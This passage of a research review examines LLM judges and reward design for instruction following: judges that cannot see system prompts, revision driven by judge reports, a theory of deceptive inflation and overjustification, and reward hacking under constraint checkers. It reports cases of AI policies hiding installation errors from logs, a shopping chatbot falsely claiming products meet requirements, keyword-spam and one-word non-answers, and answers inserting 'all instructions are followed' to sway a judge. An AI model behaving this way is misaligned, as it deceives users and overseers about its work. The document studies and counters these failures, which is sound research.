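| Original | Response | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Variant A | Response | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Variant B | Response | 68.4 | 49.4 |

The neutral labels recovered all the lost accuracy for requests under variant A but reduced the judges' accuracy to chance for responses under variant B. Across the study's three datasets, accuracy under the variants rose in eight of ten comparisons and fell in two. Neutral labels are worth trying, but a developer would have to check the result on each policy.

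These findings matter for training because a judge that gives the same verdict under two different sets of instructions is no more useful than one that saw neither. Suppose a publisher's system prompt allows graphic violence in crime fiction, and the reward judge sees this permission but still marks the violence down. The policy learns to write milder scenes for this publisher, just as it would from a judge that couldn't see the permission. The developer may find this problem harder to notice, because the judge's prompt contains the right instruction.

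Safety is probably a hard case, because developers train models heavily to recognise harm and may want safety judges to resist instructions that redefine it. They have less reason to want a judge to resist a 60-word limit. The prompts also asked the judges for a label without an explanation, which may have made it harder to apply an unfamiliar rule. The newest of the 13 models came out in March 2026, so newer ones may do better.

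Some judges were easier to steer than others, and a judge that followed one variant tended to follow the other (correlations between 0.55 and 0.65). GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability had no clear relationship with accuracy on the original policy, so a developer can't choose a judge for an unusual policy by how well it agrees with people on an ordinary one.

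### Criteria that oppose the judge's preference

Rules can also conflict with a judge's own preferences outside safety. Alongside their reward models, Jin and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons, each with a human-written criterion. They first asked a judge which response it preferred without any criterion. They then grouped the comparisons by whether this preference matched the correct answer under the criterion, and tested the judge again with the criterion in its prompt.

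Accuracy was lower when the criterion opposed the judge's original preference than when it agreed, by 26 points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that ignored the criterion and always repeated its original choice would show a drop of 100 points, because it would be right on every comparison where the criterion agreed with that choice and wrong on every comparison where the criterion opposed it. So these judges often changed their choices when the criterion required it.

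The drop probably also overstates how much the judges resisted the criterion. A judge's original preference can conflict with the correct answer because the judge misread a picture or missed a mistake, and the criterion wouldn't fix that. These comparisons all fall into the group where the two conflict, which makes that group harder for reasons unrelated to following instructions. Both models are old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current judges.

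In ContextualJudgeBench, which tests a related ability, the judge receives a source text with each pair of responses and must choose the better one on grounds such as faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. For some pairs, the judge must decide whether a response should have declined to answer. Alloula and colleagues note that the best judge in the benchmark's original tests, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55%.

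*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026) reports that most of the open-weight models and specialist reward models it covers scored only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Many favoured the shorter response, which helped them on conciseness and hurt them on completeness. They also often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal when the source didn't contain enough information. Judges that the researchers trained on legal comparisons and data from the benchmark did better in most categories, and the best was an 8-billion-parameter version of Ministral.

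The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the training and test data came from the same source. The comparison also left out closed models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest judges of late 2026 would do. The result can't be compared directly with o1's 55% either, because some benchmarks count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

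These scores show that including a source text in the prompt doesn't guarantee a good verdict. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the scores can't measure how much the source helped, because every judge in the benchmark receives it.

Judges can also appear to check stated constraints better than they do. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) gives them instructions with several constraints and asks for a verdict of yes, partly or no on each. Most constraints in the benchmark are satisfied, so a judge can have high accuracy while missing many of those that aren't. If 90% were satisfied, a judge that always answered yes would be right 90% of the time and never find a violation. Averaging the F1 scores for the three verdicts exposes the problem, because this judge would get 0.95 for yes and 0 for the other two, for an average of 0.32.

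Missed violations matter more in training than one might expect from the 90% figure, because once a policy meets most of its constraints, further improvement depends on the reward detecting the failures that remain.

### Telling the judge who is asking

Often nobody has written down the relevant conditions. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who asks whether coffee is good for them. An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but be unacceptable for someone with high blood pressure. The paper also examines 3,580 queries from five datasets used to evaluate language models. For just over half, three language models all agreed that a good answer needed more context.

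The researchers had models invent that context as follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." Each query had about nine such pairs on average. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

The experiment then compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the answering model saw | What the judge saw |
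|---|---|---|
| Standard | Query | Query |
| Context for the judge only | Query | Query and context |
| Context for both | Query and context | Query and context |

Judges chose between answers from two models or called a tie. For each pair of models, the researchers used five LLM judges and excluded the two models being compared, in case they favoured their own answers. The researchers also collected 2,700 ratings from people.

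Context raised agreement among LLM judges by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points and agreement among people by about 3 to 5 points. Judges also based their reasons on surface features such as style less often, by 5 to 7 points. This fits the idea that a judge without instructions has to supply its own standard, which varies from judge to judge.

Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the LLM judges may simply have checked whether each answer met the listed requirements. That would make their verdicts more consistent, but they could all overlook the same factual error. People who were given the context also had to mark whether each answer met each requirement before choosing a winner, and working through this checklist could explain some of the extra agreement among them.

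Adding context changed the win rates enough to reverse the winner in some pairs. The models in each pair were neighbours on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, so a small shift could change their order. The reversals still matter when people use such comparisons to choose a model. A model that writes good general answers might win when the judge's prompt contains only the query, but lose to a model that adapts better when the prompt also describes who is asking.

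Giving the context only to the judge also let the researchers see which users the models' default answers suited. These answers seemed to fit people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies better than others. People and LLM judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this, so the finding is tentative. Training on these scores would have the same weakness as training on any hidden specification, though a model that doesn't know whether the user has high blood pressure could still ask or mention the risk.

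A fourth arrangement is missing, in which the model sees the context and the judge doesn't. This happens whenever the policy has a system prompt that the judge isn't shown. To measure its effect, researchers would have the same judge compare answers written with the context twice, once with the context and once without. The standard arrangement can't replace this test, because its answers aren't adapted to any particular user's needs. A judge without the context would probably be hardest on the answers that had adapted most, such as one with a blood pressure warning that nobody in the visible conversation had asked for.

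*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures how context from an AI agent's peers changes the agent's answer when agents work in groups and, separately, how the same context changes the judge's verdict on that answer. The verdicts depended on the answers, which judge the researchers used, and what that judge saw. Published evaluations rarely report these details about the judge, so when two evaluations rank the same systems differently, readers often can't tell whether the judges saw the same information.

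## What goes wrong when a system acts on a blind judge

In an evaluation, a wrong verdict produces a misleading number. If a system uses the verdict to train a policy or correct a response, the error also changes what users receive.

### Why following instructions can cost points

Following a condition often makes a response shorter, plainer or less complete. A 60-word limit cuts out detail, and a reading age of ten rules out precise medical terms. A judge that can't see these conditions may mark the response down for what it leaves out. For example, it may score a 60-word answer about ibuprofen below a fuller one, in which case the policy gets more reward by ignoring the limit.

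These errors are unlikely to cancel out. Developers have little reason to specify what a model would do anyway, so system prompts tend to contain departures from its usual behaviour. An LLM judge that can't see the system prompt probably prefers something close to that usual behaviour, because it is a similar kind of model, so it will tend to mark down the responses that the system prompt changed most. For example, text entirely in lowercase looks careless to a judge that can't see that the user asked for it.

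Some conditions don't create this incentive. For example, most judges would prefer a response that explains each step, so a blind judge may reward the policy for following an instruction to do so.

In training, a blind judge's scores make the policy more likely to produce whatever the judge prefers. When a system revises its answers, the judge's written complaints push it in the same direction. For example, the judge reports that the ibuprofen answer is too brief and omits side effects, so the policy adds three sentences and the answer grows to 95 words. The policy can still read the word limit in its prompt, but it also has a list of faults to fix.

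### Revising answers on a judge's report

Kumar and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used IFEval because a program can check its constraints, whereas a second LLM judge might have made the same errors as the first and counted the resulting damage as improvement.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B had written 1,080 responses, which met 84% of their 1,664 constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each response three times and wrote a report listing every fault it raised in any of the three readings. If it raised any, the model that had written the response revised it, with the original instruction still available. Otherwise, the response stayed as it was. The program then checked every constraint again.

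| What the policy received | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a response-only judge | 90 | 331 | −14.5 |
| Instruction to revise, with no report | 98 | 56 | +2.5 |
| Report from an informed judge | 128 | 64 | +3.8 |
| Informed judge's list of constraint types | 93 | 78 | +0.9 |
| The program's list of failed constraints | about 111 | 13 | +5.9 |

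With the blind judge's reports, the policy fixed about as many constraints as it did with no report, but broke six times as many. The judge had complained about 185 of the 331 constraints the policy broke, even though the response already satisfied them. The policy broke the other 146, which the judge had not mentioned, while editing something else.

The informed judge did only slightly better than an instruction to revise with no report. On a subset of 300 responses it did slightly worse, gaining 4.8 points compared with 5.9. These results are strong evidence that acting on a blind judge's report is harmful, but weak evidence that an informed report helps more than just telling the policy to revise.

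The blind judge in this test saw neither the request nor the constraints, which is unusual in practice. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested a request-only judge on the 300 responses. Another model removed every requirement about format, length, case, keywords and structure from each request, as if those requirements had been in a system prompt. The judge saw the edited request and the response.

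Acting on the reports of the judge that saw the request fixed 28 constraints but broke 66, which lowered the pass rate by 8.0 points. That is 13.9 points worse than the bare instruction. Two repeats gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points. On the same responses, acting on the response-only judge's reports lowered the pass rate by 12.0 points, so seeing the request reduced the loss by only about a third, and that reduction is uncertain.

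This exploratory test is the paper's closest to a judge that reads the user's message but not the system prompt. A language model rewrote the requests to remove the constraints, so some may still have hinted at a constraint or lost other content. The constraints were also ones a program can check, and hiding a rule about tone or policy from the judge might do more or less harm.

### More rounds and partial instructions

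When the policy revised the 300 responses over three rounds using the response-only judge's reports, the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%. Most of the drop came in the first round, but the judge assessed the revised responses afresh each time, and the policy kept breaking more constraints than it fixed.

Over three rounds, the informed judge's reports raised the pass rate by 4.8 points, then 2.5, then 0.2, to about 92.6%, compared with 89.9% for the bare instruction. This advantage was fragile, because the pass rate ended at 87.4% when the researchers sampled the informed judge once per round instead of three times.

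They also tried showing the judge a random part of each instruction. They aimed to show half of the constraints, but the judge saw 63%. After one round, the pass rate fell 12.0 points when the judge saw no constraints, rose 4.2 points when it saw 63% and rose 4.8 points when it saw all of them.

These results don't show that a developer can safely leave out a third of the system prompt. The averages combine the constraints the judge saw with those it didn't, so gains on the visible constraints could mask losses on the hidden ones. The partial list also had a different format from the full instruction. It may have helped mainly by giving the judge something definite to check, which would make it less likely to criticise the response's general quality.

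Acting on fewer complaints reduced the harm from the blind judge but did not remove it. In a separate run, the pass rate fell by 10.1 points when the policy acted on every complaint, by 5.5 when it acted on the three most severe, and by 3.8 when it acted on only one.

### How accurate the complaints have to be

Kumar and colleagues think the harm depends mainly on how many of the judge's complaints are wrong. The informed judge wrongly flagged 52% of the constraints that responses already satisfied when it wrote free-text reports, and 61% when it listed constraint types. The program's list wrongly included only 1%. Gains were larger when fewer satisfied constraints were flagged, at 7.4 points for the program's list, 5.9 for free text and 1.3 for constraint types.

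Giving the policy only a score from 1 to 5 led to a gain of 3.6 points, less than the 5.9 from telling it to revise with no score. A low score suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show the policy what to change. Reinforcement learning also uses bare scores, but it compares them across several responses, which a policy revising a single answer can't do.

Accuracy doesn't explain everything. When the researchers asked the informed judge whether the response satisfied every constraint, instead of whether it was good, its complaints about satisfied constraints fell from 55% to 41%, and it found fault with 228 of the 300 responses, down from 275. But the pass rate rose 5.5 points with the new question and 6.5 with the old one, too small a difference to mean much. The researchers also arrived at the accuracy explanation only after their original prediction about IFEval failed. The explanation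 held in two later tests, but each compared just three kinds of feedback, one of which was perfect by construction.

### Other tasks and a second judge

The same procedure gave less uniform results on two more datasets. Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to 300 factual questions from HaluEval and 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question but not the passage containing the facts. On GSM8K, it saw the worked solution but not the problem. The researchers then repeated all three experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

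The table shows the change in percentage points after one round, with the 300-response subset for IFEval.

| Dataset | Instruction to revise only | Gemini, blind | Gemini, informed | Haiku, blind | Haiku, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.9 | −12.0 | +4.8 | −9.2 | +7.1 |
| HaluEval | −3.0 | −3.7 | +1.3 | −7.3 | +15.7 |
| GSM8K | −19.3 | −3.7 | −2.0 | −3.7 | +5.7 |

Feedback from a blind judge lowered the score in all six cases, and two further runs with Haiku also gave losses every time. But the losses on GSM8K are small enough to be due to chance, and Gemini's loss on HaluEval is about the same as the loss from just asking for a revision. Whether an informed judge helped depended on which model was judging. Haiku's informed reports raised scores on all three datasets, while Gemini's led the policy to fix 23 arithmetic solutions and break 29.

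On arithmetic, the empty instruction to revise did the most harm. The policy spoiled 69 of its 265 correct solutions and corrected only about 11 of its 35 wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a policy can check an IFEval response by rereading the instruction, but has nothing comparable to consult after working through an arithmetic problem. Asking it to revise may imply that its answer is wrong.

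Part of the difference may also come from how many solutions the policy revised. With the empty instruction, it was told to revise every solution, but with a judge, it was told to revise only those in which the judge found a fault. So the arithmetic result is a poor argument for using a blind judge, since making no revisions would have been better than either.

Both policies are also small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger policy might detect that a complaint conflicts with its instructions and ignore the complaint.

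### Why revision results don't predict training results

All of these experiments changed responses at run time. None used reinforcement learning or changed a model's parameters, so a bad revision had no effect on the next request.

Training with a blind judge could turn out better or worse than revision. A judge that is equally harsh on every response does no harm in training, whereas in revision each false complaint can prompt a damaging edit. But a policy that revises an answer can still weigh each complaint against its instructions, while a trained policy may lose the habit of following a condition, which would affect every later conversation. The 14.5-point fall therefore doesn't predict the result of a training run, though the blind judge's preference for responses that ignore the condition would push training in the same direction.

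### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of what training does when the evaluator misses something. In it, a person compares two runs of an AI system but sees only part of each. The person forms a belief about what happened from the visible parts and tends to prefer the run that seems better under that belief.

G is the true value of a run, and G_obs is its expected value given what the evaluator saw. If the same events always produce the same observations, ordinary training on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of the one with the highest J, the average of G.

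The evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

- The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G).
- The underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, neither of which requires intent. Both compare a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value J. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better to the evaluator, meaning that its J_obs is higher. It shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower.

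They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy favoured by training isn't truly the best and the truly best policy isn't favoured by training. The reason is short. For any single run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, so averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

The favoured policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. Its average overestimation minus its average underestimation must therefore be larger, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is called overjustification.

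In their example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point. The assistant can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failure does not appear in the log, but the failure then subtracts 6.

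If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5). An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

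The table compares this case with one in which CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log showing only the drivers hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers | True value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | True value, suspicious evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
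| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the more trusting evaluator, training favours hiding errors (deceptive inflation), although leaving them visible is better. With the suspicious evaluator, the best choice is to stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up, so training favours a nearly hopeless attempt with errors visible (overjustification). Lang and colleagues trained small policies with a simulated evaluator, and the policies made these same choices.

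The theory also applies to a judge that can't see the stated conditions, if we count the conditions as part of what happened. In the earlier example, 70% of users want a long answer about ibuprofen and 30% want a short one, and a judge that sees only the request scores long answers 0.7 and short answers 0.3. A policy that always gives the requested length has a true value of 1, but its average score is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A policy that always writes long answers has a true value of 0.7 and an average score of 0.7, so the judge scores the worse policy higher.

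Switching from the requested length to long answers raises the average overestimation from 0 to 0.21 and lowers the average underestimation from 0.42 to 0.21. The switch meets both definitions, even though the policy hid nothing and didn't lie.

A more natural case of overjustification would be a policy that opens with "You asked for under 60 words, so this is brief." The sentence could earn a higher score from a judge that can't see the limit, but it uses several of the user's 60 words. If the instruction came from a confidential system prompt, the sentence would also reveal part of that prompt. This is only a guess at how a policy might adapt.

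If developers know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, they can correct for it during training. In Lang and colleagues' small tests, this correction led to the truly best choice in three of four cases, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the policy still hid its errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors are hidden, and the comparisons couldn't rule out that hiding errors was worth more.

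### What training experiments have tested

No published training experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of hiding a system prompt from the judge. Such an experiment would train the same policy twice on the same prompts, show the judge the system prompt in only one run, and then count violations with a program.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closest, but their evaluator lacked facts rather than instructions. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who were played by another language model. The chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, but the shopper could not. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation.

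The researchers also measured how well the purchase turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. As training on the immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while this measure fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

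For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained another chatbot on ratings that the simulated shopper gave only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. They then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
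| How well the purchase turned out | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so their immediate ratings didn't reveal the difference. This is good evidence that training can exploit what an evaluator can't check. It is weaker evidence about hidden instructions, because the chatbot raised its ratings by making false claims, whereas a policy can ignore a hidden word limit without claiming anything.

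Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, varied whether a reward model saw the documents behind a response. They wanted to detect whether a company had trained on private documents, so they planted feedback that favoured a distinctive style whenever a document contained a certain marker. On each of two datasets, they trained 50 policies with the documents and 50 without, then measured how much the marker raised each policy's tendency to use that style. On one dataset, this test identified 67% of the policies trained with documents and wrongly flagged 10% of those trained without. But for the policies trained without documents, the experiment removed them from the policy's prompts as well as the reward model's input, so it can't separate the effect of a blind judge from that of a blind policy.

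Agarwal's recipe experiment doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Its blind reward didn't generally score fuller answers higher, and its informed version failed too, so there is no successful informed run to compare the blind one with.

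## Checkers that see the constraints but not the request

A judge that doesn't see the policy's instructions can penalize a response for following them. But a program that checks only the constraints can pass a response that ignores the request, such as "Drink some water when you are hot" as an explanation of ibuprofen. Few models would write that without being trained to, but using such a check as the reward can train them to.

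### Training on constraints that a program can check

IFEval tests 25 kinds of constraint, and by 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argued that models had overfitted to those 25. The paper introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

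They also released IFTrain, a set of 29 other constraints for training, each with a program to check it. To make a training prompt, they took a request from a public dataset and added one or more constraints. The policy wrote 16 responses, the programs checked each constraint, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The reward did not measure whether a response answered the request. A few of the constraints required the policy to repeat the request without answering it.

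Training raised the score of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3 DPO, from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues called this over-optimisation. In their example, the user asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and wanted at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. The response was only the keywords in bold, repeated over and over.

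Developers still use this kind of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,400 steps of training on such constraints, with programs chosen over a learned reward model to avoid reward hacking. A program is harder to fool than a learned model about whether a keyword appears, but the flower shop response passed without fooling the program.

### The term that the reward leaves out

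In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what is missing. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. The first term on the right measures whether the response meets the constraints, and the second measures how likely the response is given only the request. The usual reward, the fraction of constraints that the response satisfies, approximates the first term and omits the second.

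If a program can determine whether a response meets the constraints, p(c | y, x) is either 1 or 0. The formula then amounts to taking the answers a model would give to the request alone, discarding those that break a constraint, and keeping the rest in their original proportions. Suppose 5% of a model's ordinary answers about ibuprofen have fewer than 60 words. The aim is to write answers like those. The sentence about water also passes, but it would stay extremely rare because it is such an unlikely answer to the request. The checker, however, gives both kinds of response a reward of 1.

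In theory, the KL penalty should partly make up for a checker that isn't shown the request. At the optimum derived earlier, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so nonsense becomes common only if it already made up a large share of the responses that pass. This can happen when a constraint is hard. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are one-line non-answers, and 90% of those pass. The other 99% are full answers, of which only 3% pass. Non-answers make up 23% of the responses that pass.

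In practice, training can go further than this optimum, because each update favours the kinds of response that pass most often, and a very short response has fewer chances to break a rule. Yoon and colleagues used a KL penalty of only 0.001, which is probably too weak to stop the drift towards very short responses.

### How much worse the answers became

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and the same Tülu model. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. But response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

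One user asked what a Python function does and wanted no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the policy gave a short explanation that met the limit and earned a 7 for quality. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the limit but earned a 1.

The quality ratings also have a weakness, because the judge saw the request but not the constraints. It may mark down an answer for using only words with prime-number lengths, even though the user asked for that. IFBench also includes a few instructions to ignore the request, and the judge would give a very low score to a response that correctly followed them. So part of the fall in the ratings comes from following the constraints.

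That can't explain the whole decline, though. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the response met the constraints both before and after training, compared with 2.05 points where it met them only after training. The decline was steepest for constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the policies before training, and responses to those prompts also became much shorter. This fits the idea that hard constraints favour non-answers.

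The pattern also appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of *Olmo 3* checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. The *Olmo 3* team's own results for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model are similar:

| Stage | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.4 | 78.6 |
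| After 750 steps | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| After 2,300 steps | 68.1 | 69.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter version was an exception: its AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1. Both models also trained on mathematics, code and chat, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause of the larger model's decline.

Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models that satisfied more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers, although all of the models did well on the requests alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its answer to one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. A customer could easily miss this problem, because the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores.

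### Adding a judge that reads the request

An obvious remedy is to have a second judge score the answer itself. Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. If V is the reward from the programs and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

| Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
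|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The threshold may partly explain the smaller gain. The researchers applied a threshold of 7, roughly the reward model's average score, to every prompt. Pairwise training doesn't put scores for different prompts on the same scale, so a 7 could be easy to reach on one request and nearly impossible on another.

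The formula also leaves some incentive to write nonsense. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a non-answer that meets it earns 0.5, while a helpful answer that just misses it earns nothing.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed that incentive by requiring a response to pass two tests. One checks the constraints, and the other uses an LLM judge to decide whether the response does what the user wanted. A response that fails either test gets a reward of 0.

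The study measured reward hacking with trap prompts. One asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an example. A model that copies the example instead of writing a title has fallen into the trap. The traps did not affect the reward, so the policy had no incentive to learn to avoid them. When only programs gave the reward, the policy fell into as many as 66% of the traps. The intent check reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6% in the main comparison, while a KL penalty without the check did not solve the problem. A run without the check still scored 90.0% on IFEval, so that score did not reveal the hacking.

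Another option is to mix in other training data. *Olmo 3* reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on IFEval constraints alone, its AlpacaEval scores fell as its IFEval scores rose. Adding prompts from other areas, including chat scored by an LLM judge, kept AlpacaEval high with about the same IFEval score. But the 32-billion-parameter model declined even with mixed data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead added training on a judge's preferences after the reinforcement learning stage, and chat scores rose by 8.7 points for the smaller model and 25.9 for the larger. This doesn't show that the order matters, because preference training might have helped just as much before reinforcement learning.

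A second judge takes more compute and gives the policy something else to exploit. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), which used an LLM judge with a rubric, the policy added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the researchers had to add a criterion against these claims. Relying on a reward model alone can make answers grow rather than shrink. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a baseline trained with a reward model became unstable because its responses grew too long, even with a length penalty. Another baseline, trained on checkable constraints, scored 89.4 on IFEval but got worse on difficult open-ended requests.

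### Why rewarding likelihood needs a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues avoid a second judge by using the reference policy, which training with a KL penalty already keeps in memory. They remove the constraints from the prompt and calculate how likely each response is as an answer to the request alone:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) · Σ_t log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The term log p(y | x) in Bayes' rule is the sum of these logarithms, not their average. But rewarding the sum would favour short responses, because almost every extra token lowers it.

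The average has a different flaw, because the policy can raise it by repeating itself. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is almost certain, so its tokens have log probabilities close to zero. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.5. If the policy adds 300 tokens of repetition that average −0.1, the overall average rises to −0.45, though the answer is worse.

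To test this, the researchers added a bonus of 0.1·exp(ℓ) to any response that satisfied at least one constraint. In the example, the repetition would nearly triple the bonus, from 0.022 to 0.064. The policy learned to repeat itself, and its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Quality fell even lower than with the programs alone.

Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the reference policy writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request without the constraints. The likelihoods of these two responses, both calculated from the request alone, set the floor ℓ₀ and the ceiling ℓ₁. The reward is then:

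- the fraction of constraints satisfied, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- that fraction plus 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the response satisfies at least one constraint
- zero, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

A bonus of 0.1 is small, but if every response to a prompt satisfies all the constraints, the bonus may be the only difference between their rewards. The table shows the results for the smallest model without written reasoning.

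| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Programs only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Programs and unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
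| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The policy went back to very short answers without the floor and wrote longer, lower-quality ones without the ceiling. Strengthening the KL penalty was a poor substitute for the range. At β = 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00%.

Across all five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59. It achieved a little over two fifths of the gain from training on programs alone, without the loss of quality. The smaller gain may be more useful in practice, because on three benchmarks with broader criteria, CALIF beat the untrained policies in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on programs alone did so in 14.

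CALIF also did about as well as an LLM judge. For Tülu, it reached 29.78% constraint satisfaction and a quality of 5.23, compared with 26.89% and 5.43 when a 30-billion-parameter judge awarded the bonus. The judge had an advantage on quality because training and evaluation used the same judge prompt. CALIF needs at most one extra pass through the reference policy for each response.

The range is only a rough guide. The floor comes from a response that may have broken the constraints. An answer that follows an odd instruction could fall below the floor because the instruction makes its wording unusual. The ceiling comes from one random answer, so another answer drawn the same way would exceed it about half the time and receive no reward. This seems to matter less than one might expect, since bounds estimated from eight responses gave similar results.

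A more basic limit is that likelihood measures how closely a response resembles what the reference policy would write. If the reference policy tends to write that ibuprofen kills germs, CALIF won't correct the error.

### Making the answer part of the checklist

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) puts the request into the constraints. Each task in its training set, LIFT-Train, asks for a document on a topic, usually with an outline. For an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships, one constraint requires a section to use the word "tournament" at least three times, which a program can check. Another requires the section to explain how the championships began, and an LLM judge decides whether it does. Following the outline makes up 10% of the reward, and all the other constraints together make up 90%.

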